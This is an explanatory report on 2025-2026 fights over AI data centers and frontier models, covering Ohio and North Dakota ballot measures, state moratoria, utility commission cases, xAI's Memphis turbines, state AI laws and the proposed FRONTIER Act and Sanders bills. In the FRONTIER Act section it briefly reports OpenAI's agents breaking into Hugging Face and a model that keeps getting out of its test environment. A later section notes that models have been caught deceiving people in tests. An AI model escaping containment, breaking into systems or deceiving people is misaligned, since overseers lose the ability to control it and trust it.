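In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million development on 146 acres at the edge of Upper Sandusky, an Ohio city of about 6,600 people. Smartland would build a 150-megawatt gas plant and sell the electricity to a data center next door, which another company would own. Residents heard about the plan early, through a local newspaper article that one of them posted on Facebook and hundreds of others shared. Angela Huffman helped organize the response. She farms about ten miles away and runs Farm Action, a national group that opposes corporate concentration in agriculture.

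Residents filled council meetings and requested public records, and Smartland withdrew its zoning application. The residents kept going because the company could apply again. On July 6 the council unanimously passed a six-month moratorium, half the length residents had asked for. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, the group behind the statewide amendment, worked with residents on a charter amendment to ban any data center with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Only voters can change a city's charter in Ohio, so the council would not be able to repeal the ban on its own, as it could the moratorium.

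The petition nearly fell short of the required number of signatures. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* recounts that organizers initially heard they needed 155 valid signatures. They submitted 301 on August 3, and officials rejected 109, leaving 192. The organizers then learned that the charter required 212. On August 5, hours before the deadline, they submitted 50 more, of which officials accepted 37, bringing the total to 229, 17 more than required. At the first batch's acceptance rate of 64 percent, they would have needed to collect about 333 signatures to reach 212 valid ones.

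On November 3 the amendment passed by 1,893 votes to 568. Smartland wrote on Facebook that it respected the result and would take time to reflect. But the ban applies only within the city limits. Some of the townships outside have no comparable zoning, so Huffman and others have started working with people there.

Many of Ohio's measures use the 25-megawatt figure. National Law Review, in an analysis for developers, notes that it roughly separates what the public thinks of as a normal data center from the huge campuses that worry people most. Critics say it has no clear technical basis. It is also a poor guide to what a data center is used for. The month-long training run described earlier would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it needs only about 15 megawatts and would be legal in Upper Sandusky. A data center under the cap would, however, be too small to train the newest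 frontier models in any reasonable time.

Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900, had much less time. Applied Digital announced a $3 billion AI data center there in August 2025 and held the first public meeting about it on August 25 (McDonald, 2025, *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition*). Sixteen days later, on September 10, the council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial at a special meeting, while opponents pressed signs against the windows of a full city hall (Dubensky, 2025, *Harwood Signs Off on Data Center*).

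Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. He later told Business Insider that he didn't regret it. If he had refused, he said, the data center would almost certainly have gone to neighboring Fargo, and Harwood would have received no taxes from it. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* relayed the interview in Romanian. Hankey's concern had some basis because Fargo was still trying to bring the site within its city limits when Harwood approved the project.

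Michael Swartz, a resident, then proposed a charter amendment to require independent reviews and public hearings before the town approved any large industrial project. It would not have affected the campus already under construction. He needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days, but on November 3 voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105, after the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it. A councilman, Chris Higgins, said it might have led Applied Digital to take its land out of the city, which would have cost Harwood tax revenue. Swartz, who paid for his campaign himself, complained about the town's wording of the question, saying "Even I would've voted no," according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

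The two cases suggest that opponents do better before construction starts, because afterward a town has tax revenue to lose. But voters in the Ohio cities of Trenton and Piqua passed 25-megawatt caps after companies had already won approval for large projects. In Trenton, the state chamber of commerce and the developer Prologis helped pay for the campaign against the cap. Harwood's measure covered every large industrial project and offered voters additional reviews rather than a limit. Harwood officials had also warned of a specific loss. With only one defeat to examine, it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

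### The votes of November 3, 2026

Published totals for that day's ballot measures range from about 40 to 47. National Law Review's count of 41 is the most useful because it covers only local measures on the November 3 ballot, in ten states, and excludes undecided contests. Harwood was the only town in that count to vote against new limits. Evans counts 47, but two of those contests were still undecided when he wrote. Trackers may also differ in how they count a town with several questions. In Ohio, Evans found 18 communities voting, but his headline refers to 21 contests.

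Many of the 40 successful measures were not bans. Limits on electrical demand were the most common kind, particularly in the Midwest. Several towns in Maine adopted 180-day pauses. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters backed a rule requiring data centers that receive tax incentives to post a bond guaranteeing the revenue they have promised. A Kansas measure went further and imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters agree to lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Piqua, voters also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data center the year before. The commissioners had approved it as an emergency measure, which let them skip the usual three readings.

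The margins were large, but the towns were not a random sample. More than half the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Capital B, so many of the votes were held where people were already organized. Even so, a Quinnipiac poll in September found that 72 percent of voters nationally would oppose a data center in their community. Ohio voters who talked to reporters mostly cited electricity bills, noise, water and secrecy. The results are therefore good evidence that people don't want data centers nearby, but weaker evidence of what they think should happen to AI models.

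The New Republic lists two more upcoming votes on whether to finance or prohibit data centers, one in Arkansas on December 1 and one in North Dakota on December 15. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first vote in the series in April 2026, when 66 percent of voters supported requiring public approval for any special tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities often use such districts to pay for the roads and pipes that a new development needs.

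### Where local power stops

Whether the new caps apply to projects already under way depends on vested rights. Trenton's cap blocks the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center, but Prologis says the cap does not affect the 250-megawatt data center it has started to build there. Nick Owens, a lawyer and co-founder of Conserve Ohio, disagreed in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, arguing that Prologis has done only site work and may not have secured the right to continue at that size. Ohio's courts have not settled when a project this large is protected from a rule change. Piqua's officials say they don't know whether their city's cap affects Meta's data center.

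A town that changes its rules after a developer has proposed a project can also face an expensive lawsuit. Thor Equities, a real estate company, sued Urbana, Ohio, in June 2026 after a moratorium and new zoning rules made its proposed data center ineligible. It has offered to pay the city $50 million in stages if the city lets it build. If Urbana keeps fighting the lawsuit, it could be liable for more than $100 million, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). That is about $9,000 for each of its roughly 11,000 residents. On November 3, about three-quarters of Urbana's voters approved a cap of 7.5 megawatts, and the council postponed its decision on the settlement for the third time. Other developers have sued Saline Township, Michigan, and Chatham County, North Carolina, over their zoning decisions. A small town may settle such a case even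 if it has a good chance of winning.

A state can also take zoning power back from its towns. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduced local control over data centers, but New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. Even the possibility of state action can deter local officials. Officials in Hood County, Texas, dropped a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to step in, Mural reports. State officials can also slow data centers, as Governor Hochul did with New York's pause on environmental permits.

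Local limits may help some of the companies that opponents dislike. National Law Review predicts that data centers that already have approval and power will become more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build, and that the owners of existing centers may be able to charge higher rents. An AI developer that owns its data centers or has long leases would be in a better position than a newcomer still looking for space.

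A council worried about the models themselves has much less power to act. The New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI on October 5, 2026. Such a hearing can put warnings on the public record, and the council can regulate some uses of AI within the city. It already requires employers who screen applicants with automated tools to have those tools audited for bias. But it has no authority to make a developer delay a training run or withdraw a model, and refusing a building permit in Brooklyn would not stop a company from training its models in Texas. To act on warnings about frontier models, council members will mostly have to take them to the state legislature in Albany or to Congress.

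## The case for using state permits, grid connections and utility commissions

Upper Sandusky's cap on data centers applies only within the city, and a developer that Harwood turned away could have gone to Fargo. A state government can act on both sides of a city boundary, so some campaigners think the public should focus on the state. A large data center usually needs an air permit from the state, or from a county acting for it, even if it only keeps diesel generators for power cuts. The state usually also controls its water permits and regulates the utility that supplies it. According to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), most of the largest data centers could not be built anywhere in Oregon without pollution permits, even on private land.

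The industry's lawyers also think state governments matter more than they used to. McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) warned developers that decisions about their sites are "no longer confined to local planning offices". It advised them to approach governors, regulators and likely sponsors before anyone files a bill.

### Four attempts at a statewide pause

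In 2026 four states tried to pause large data centers, each by a different legal route.

| | Maine | New York | Texas | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A bill, LD 307 | Executive Order 62, using the state's environmental review law | Governor's directives to state agencies and the grid operator | Governor's letter to the environmental agency |
| What it pauses | State and local permits | Discretionary state environmental permits | Grid connections, and later environmental permits | Air and water pollution permits |
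| Threshold | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts | Unclear, apparently 75 megawatts | None stated |
| Exemptions | None for a project in Jay, which led to the veto | Medical, educational, manufacturing and some research uses; applications complete by July 14 | None stated | None stated |
| Duration | Until November 1, 2027 | Until a statewide review is finished, perhaps a year | Until an audit is finished | Until July 2027 |
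| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed in April | In force; a stricter bill was still unsigned on November 23 | Environmental permits resumed in November; audit due December 10 | Awaiting the 2027 legislature |

Maine's bill would have been the hardest to get around because it stopped towns from issuing permits too. Our Power, a group that campaigns for consumer-owned electricity, helped members of the public send nearly 6,880 letters in support, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Governor Janet Mills agreed that a moratorium was appropriate, but said in her veto message (Maine Governor's Office, 2026) that she would have signed the bill only if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in Jay. The town had worked on that project for two years and expected at least 100 permanent jobs from it. The House then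 voted 72 to 65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026).

Seth Berry, who runs Our Power, called Jay a pretext and predicted that Maine people would take up the fight town by town. Several towns did adopt pauses in November. Supporters also got a separate state law, signed by Mills, that bars data centers from business incentives, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reported.

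New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium on data center construction in July, after saying in May that she didn't want one. She did not need the legislature because she could use the state's existing environmental review law. Her order calls for a single study of the whole industry and requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to hold incomplete applications in the meantime. The public can comment on that study (National Law Review, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how long the order lasts. Kosek and Lee (2026) say in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that it lasts up to a year, while the National Law Review finds no fixed deadline in the text.

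The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and require a public hearing before any later permit. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's order. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A governor can withdraw an executive order at any time, but repealing a statute takes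 another vote.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection before any could proceed. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), from the governor's office, put the requests to connect at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. The governor's letter did not give a size threshold, so Greenberg Traurig inferred the 75-megawatt figure from the kind of projects ERCOT reviews, in *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026).

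On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Watchdog groups soon noticed that the state was still clearing some construction permits, and the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system to stop this. Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that later that month his office told the agency ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed issuing permits, although ERCOT had not published its findings. One of the first went to a $24 billion data center planned by SpaceX, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to impose a new moratorium when she takes office in January and keep it in place until legislators pass stricter laws.

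Texans may not learn much from the audit about any single project. ERCOT asked more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of the projects responded, but ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and locations. By December 3 only six had indicated they might agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state could have made disclosure a condition of connecting to the grid.

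Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, began more cautiously, by pausing requests to use state land for data centers. Local officials said this would probably change little in Eastern Oregon (OPB, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026). In October she also paused pollution permits for data centers. Less than a year earlier, the state's environmental agency had shown legislators slides that listed a permit template for data centers among its tools for faster permitting (Oregon DEQ, 2025). Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action, a group that had pushed for state action, welcomed the October pause but wants permanent laws from the legislative session that starts in January. Amazon complained that Kotek had acted abruptly and without consulting the workers, businesses and towns affected.

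The three governors who acted alone moved much faster than a legislature could have, but their pauses last only as long as they or their successors keep them. McGuireWoods counted bills for a moratorium or similar pause in about ten other states by May 2026, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, and none had become law.

### How a utility commission case runs

Between such pauses, the more routine way to contest a data center's power supply is through a trial-like case before the utility commission. A utility files an application with written testimony, and anyone with a direct interest may ask to join the case as a party, called an intervenor. Intervenors can demand documents, submit their own expert testimony and cross-examine the utility's witnesses, usually before an administrative law judge. The commission's staff often takes its own position. The commissioners then vote and issue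 an order, and a losing party can ask for a rehearing or go to court. Residents can also comment at a public meeting, but commissions generally have to decide on the evidence, which usually doesn't include comments.

Louisiana took less than ten months to approve power plants for Meta. In October 2024 the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. The plants would mainly supply a $10 billion AI data center that Meta was planning in rural Richland Parish. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists intervened in the case. They could question Entergy but not Meta, which was not a party. Much of the contract between the two companies was confidential.

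The opponents' main objection was that Meta had agreed to pay for only 15 years, while gas plants usually run for 30 or more. If Entergy wrote off the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain when Meta's contract ended, and other customers might have to pay it. They also objected to a transmission line, estimated at $550 million, whose cost Entergy planned to share among all its customers. Entergy answered that Meta's payments would cover the plants' cost during the contract and that the region would need the power afterward.

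After a hearing in July 2025, Entergy reached a settlement with the commission's staff and some other parties. The commission approved it on August 20, four to one, with Davante Lewis opposed. Opponents could appeal to a state district court and from there directly to the Louisiana Supreme Court. But judges tend to defer to a utility commission on facts, so an appeal is most likely to succeed when the commission has skipped a required step or ignored the evidence.

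Meta had started construction in December 2024, eight months before the vote. Entergy needed the commission's permission for the plants, but Meta did not need it for the data center. A refusal would still have forced Meta to find more than two gigawatts elsewhere, probably by installing its own turbines. The commissioners had to decide whether the plants served Entergy's customers at a reasonable cost, so they did not need to consider what Meta would train there.

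An expert witness can cost an intervenor tens of thousands of dollars. California's commission can order a utility to reimburse groups that contribute to a decision, but most states offer no such help, so the same few organizations appear in case after case.

### Voting for the regulators

Governors appoint utility commissioners in most states, but in about ten, including Louisiana and Georgia, voters elect them. In November 2025, after a campaign about rising electricity bills, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard defeated two Republican members of Georgia's commission, each with more than 60 percent of the vote. Democrats had last won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia in 2006.

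The election did not stop the state's largest expansion of power supply. On December 19, before the winners took their seats, the outgoing commission unanimously approved Georgia Power's plan to add about 10,000 megawatts, mostly for data centers. Republicans kept a three-to-two majority after Johnson and Hubbard joined. Even a new majority would have struggled to reverse the decision, because a utility can usually recover what it has prudently spent on plants that its regulator approved. Voters can still change who decides later cases, but to block a large expansion they need to change the commission before it approves the plan.

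### Tariffs for large loads

A utility's tariff is its published list of prices and terms. Large-load tariffs set special terms for customers that use as much power as a small city, so that households don't pay for a substation built for a data center that never opens.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved one of the strictest data center tariffs, for the utility AEP Ohio. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. One that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 therefore pays as if it used 85. It must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it must pay a fee if it leaves early. AEP Ohio later said that requests to connect had fallen from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, since developers often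 apply to several utilities for the same project.

Virginia's regulator adopted similar minimum payments for customers above 25 megawatts, with 14-year contracts. In September 2026 California's governor signed seven data center bills, several of which direct the state's utility commission to write such tariffs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). The commission will therefore set the details in cases that consumer groups can join. A 2025 Texas law imposes other duties on users of 75 megawatts or more, including cutting their power use in some circumstances, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

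Tariffs like these probably do little to restrain frontier AI, because the companies that train the largest models can best afford them. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. A tariff that drives away speculators may even shorten such a company's wait for a grid connection.

### The federal regulator's part

Under the Federal Power Act, states regulate retail electricity sales and the siting of power plants, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and the transmission lines that carry power between states. The division is less clear for a data center that connects directly to a high-voltage transmission line. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to adopt a national rule for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to those lines. State utility commissioners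 objected that the rule would take over a job the law leaves to them.

On June 18, 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting large users faster (Goldberg, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*, 2026). It declined to write the national rule itself. Each operator must either defend its existing tariff or propose a better one (Holland & Knight, *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation*, 2026). FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study requests for transmission service to large loads, but left other questions about its jurisdiction for later (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026).

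PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed to curtail power to large users that had not brought new power plants to match their demand. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A state that wants data centers to supply their own power may therefore have to require it itself.

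Congress has since given FERC a narrower task. A law that President Trump signed on December 3 speeds up federal permitting and gives the agency 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The proposal is due by early March 2027, and the public can then comment on it. The law also forbids local utilities to pass the extra cost of serving a newly connected data center on to other customers, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*. States keep their power over retail rates and may set different connection terms for data centers than for other large users.

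### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A company that doesn't want to wait for a utility can generate its own power, and the main approval it then needs is an air permit. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this when it opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, using gas turbines brought in on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits there, said portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed less than a year.

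In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs showing 35 at the site, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. The law center estimated that the 35 turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant that could emit 250 tons of a major pollutant a year generally needs a stricter permit before construction begins, and that permit requires the best available pollution controls.

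The health department took written comments and held a hearing on April 25, but the plant had already been operating for about a year. Residents of nearby Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood surrounded by industry, spoke about asthma and the pollution they already breathed. On July 2 the department approved the 15 turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, until January 2, 2027, and limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. The law center appealed to the local air pollution board on behalf of community groups, arguing that the department should have treated all the turbines as a single large source.

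xAI meanwhile bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. It again ran turbines there before it had a permit, and Mississippi's environmental agency accepted that they were temporary. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a new rule on turbines that portable or temporary use did not exempt them from air permits. Mississippi did not order xAI to shut them down. Residents objected at a hearing in February, and on March 10 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines. Mississippi law lets people aggrieved by such a permit ask the same board for a formal hearing, with witnesses, and then appeal to a state court.

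The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in federal court instead. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter directly if the government has not done so, usually after 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13 and sued 60 days later, on April 14, over 27 turbines that it said xAI was running without the permits the Act requires. Its members live close enough to breathe the exhaust, which helps it show standing to sue. A judge in such a case can order a company to stop and impose penalties of more than $100,000 a day for each violation.

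The Justice Department, under an administration that wants data centers built quickly, then intervened. The Act gives the federal government the right to join a citizen suit and argue for its own reading of the law. The NAACP kept its right to sue, but the residents now faced the federal government as well as a company in court.

The turbines link an air permit fairly directly to a frontier model, because xAI trains its Grok models at Colossus. But xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five months before the county issued any permit. The county could have delayed that model by refusing to let the turbines run without a permit. By the time of the hearing, refusing a permit could have affected only later models.

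### Ireland's connection policy

Ireland has used grid connections to restrain data centers for longer than any American state. Data centers consumed 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. In November 2021 the national energy regulator told grid operators to judge new applications by whether the local grid had spare capacity and whether the data center could generate its own power and cut its demand when supplies were short. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin and said this was likely to last until 2028.

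A grid limit can also give a local council a reason to refuse a project. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council rejected a new Google data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity for it. Some developers tried to bypass the electricity grid by applying for gas connections to generate power on site, which would have made it harder for Ireland to meet its climate targets.

In December 2025, after a public consultation, the regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or batteries that match the power they request and can supply the grid when needed. Within six years, they must also meet 80 percent of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity produced in Ireland. Grid operators still consider whether the location has enough capacity. The policy resembles what PJM tried to do, but Ireland has one national electricity regulator,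 so no state could object that the regulator had exceeded its authority.

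## The case for laws aimed at AI models and their developers

Louisiana's commissioners could have refused to let Entergy build its gas plants, but they had no say over what Meta would train with the electricity. People who want laws about AI itself see the same limit in every fight over a building or a power line. Only a legislature can forbid a company to train or release a model until a public body approves. Even the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on an export law that Congress had passed years earlier for other purposes.

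Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Nuclear licensing and drug approval support his point. A law about models would also be harder to avoid by moving. A developer that shifted a training run from Ohio to Texas would still need permission to sell the resulting model in any state that required it.

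American legislatures have used little of this power so far. Several states now regulate frontier developers, but none requires a public decision before a developer trains or releases a model.

### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set the pattern. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The month-long run described earlier would need about 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 to reach California's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15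 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A member of the public can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services but can't sue a developer for breaking the act. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger. The act gives nobody the power to stop a model, and a company that writes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied. The act also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't go further.

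In 2026 California added two acts on outside checks of AI, neither of which requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. SB 813 covers independent organizations that assess how developers handle risk. Early drafts made the assessment voluntary and offered some protection in lawsuits to developers that passed it. AB 1405 covers the auditors of AI systems. The original bill required auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. That version would have given residents a clearer way to complain about an auditor than about a model. Governor Newsom signed an order in September to speed up the state's independent oversight law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

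Illinois's SB 315, also from 2026, largely follows California's outline but requires large developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety plans. An audit can catch a company violating its plan, which residents are unlikely to discover themselves. But the audit requirement doesn't let the state halt a model whose developer followed a plan that was too weak.

### What New York's bill lost on the way into law

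New York's RAISE Act shows how such a law can change before it passes. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025. His draft required the largest developers to write a safety plan, have an outside auditor review it, and disclose serious incidents, and it protected employees who raised concerns. The version the legislature passed in June omitted the audit and the employee protections. It still forbade a developer to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

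Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and technology companies lobbied her in the meantime. In December she proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of California's law. After negotiating with the sponsors, she signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year, a common arrangement in New York. The amended act covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

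The supporters lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. They also gained an office that wasn't in the bill the legislature first passed. It sits in the state's Department of Financial Services, collects disclosures from developers and publishes an annual report. If Baumgartner and Jones are right that institutions outlast the attention that created them, the office may matter more than the larger fines would have. Residents can't sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

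California's history is similar. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote SB 53 without either provision. The clause that might have kept a model off the market did not survive the governor's objections in either state. Even that clause would not have required developers to get the state's permission before a release. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to challenge that judgment.

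### The FRONTIER Act's stop order

The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government halt a training run, a power it lacked when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts California's threshold of 10^26 operations and then groups developers by how much they have spent and taken in. All developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and publish a risk report with each new model. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must also publish a safety plan that meets federal minimum standards and pay for an annual audit. Those that have spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also hire a federally licensed verifier.

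The verifier would do more than an ordinary auditor, who checks whether a company followed its plan. It would judge whether the plan itself was good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm chosen and paid by the developer would therefore weigh the chance of a mass-casualty attack against benefits such as faster drug research. The government could refuse public requests for the firm's report, because the bill exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

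The bill would also require a large developer to file a statement of who owns it and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The official who receives the statement would have no say over whether the training should go ahead.

The stop order comes in two stages. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the department must justify the order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a fresh finding. Disobeying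 an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training a close copy.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in as a loss of control over a model, but the Secretary would have had more trouble justifying a stop order, since nothing public about the break-in suggests harm on that scale. Stop orders seem better suited to a model that can help build a biological weapon than to one that keeps getting out of its test environment.

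The bill would give the public a small role. Anyone could send the Commerce Department a confidential incident report, but the department must review every report from a developer and only "may" review one from the public. The bill also has no procedure for outsiders to request a stop order, whereas anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut down a reactor. The closest equivalent is the verifier's duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

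The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An unexplained order like the one against Anthropic would then be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions. Giving the power to one Cabinet member makes clear who is responsible, but it also lets a president who dislikes limits on AI prevent every order by appointing someone who agrees.

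### Sanders's two pauses

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may proceed unless an official finds a danger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 23, 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The most advanced developers would have to pause until officials had written rules and the department was running with a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before they began development and get approval before they released anything to the public. That approval would be a full permission point, although the sponsors don't mention a public hearing in their summary.

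The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but its sponsors changed their definition of the term within three weeks. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Sanders's office, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say existing models already do. The release that accompanied the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

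A separate ban on "precursor" traits may have more immediate effects. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people in tests, so the ban, if read strictly, might cover products already on sale. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

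The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department unable to write rules. One who wanted faster development could fill the department with people who would approve nearly everything.

Sanders had already tried to combine this approach with the campaign against data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed certain laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to, among other things, require federal review and approval of AI products before release, share AI's profits with the public, keep household electricity bills from rising, and let affected communities reject a data center. The bill thus uses data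 centers, which government can easily find and inspect, as leverage to get rules for AI models, which are harder to find and inspect.

The bill would restrain developers more than the state pauses do. New York's pause applies only to sites of at least 50 megawatts, while this bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", with no minimum size. Its ban on upgrades might also prevent companies from putting newer chips into existing buildings. But training could continue on existing machines, so the next few models might be little affected. The bill would require quarterly public reports on each data center's water, noise and energy use and on its agreements with governments and utilities. Residents now learn about some of these agreements too late.

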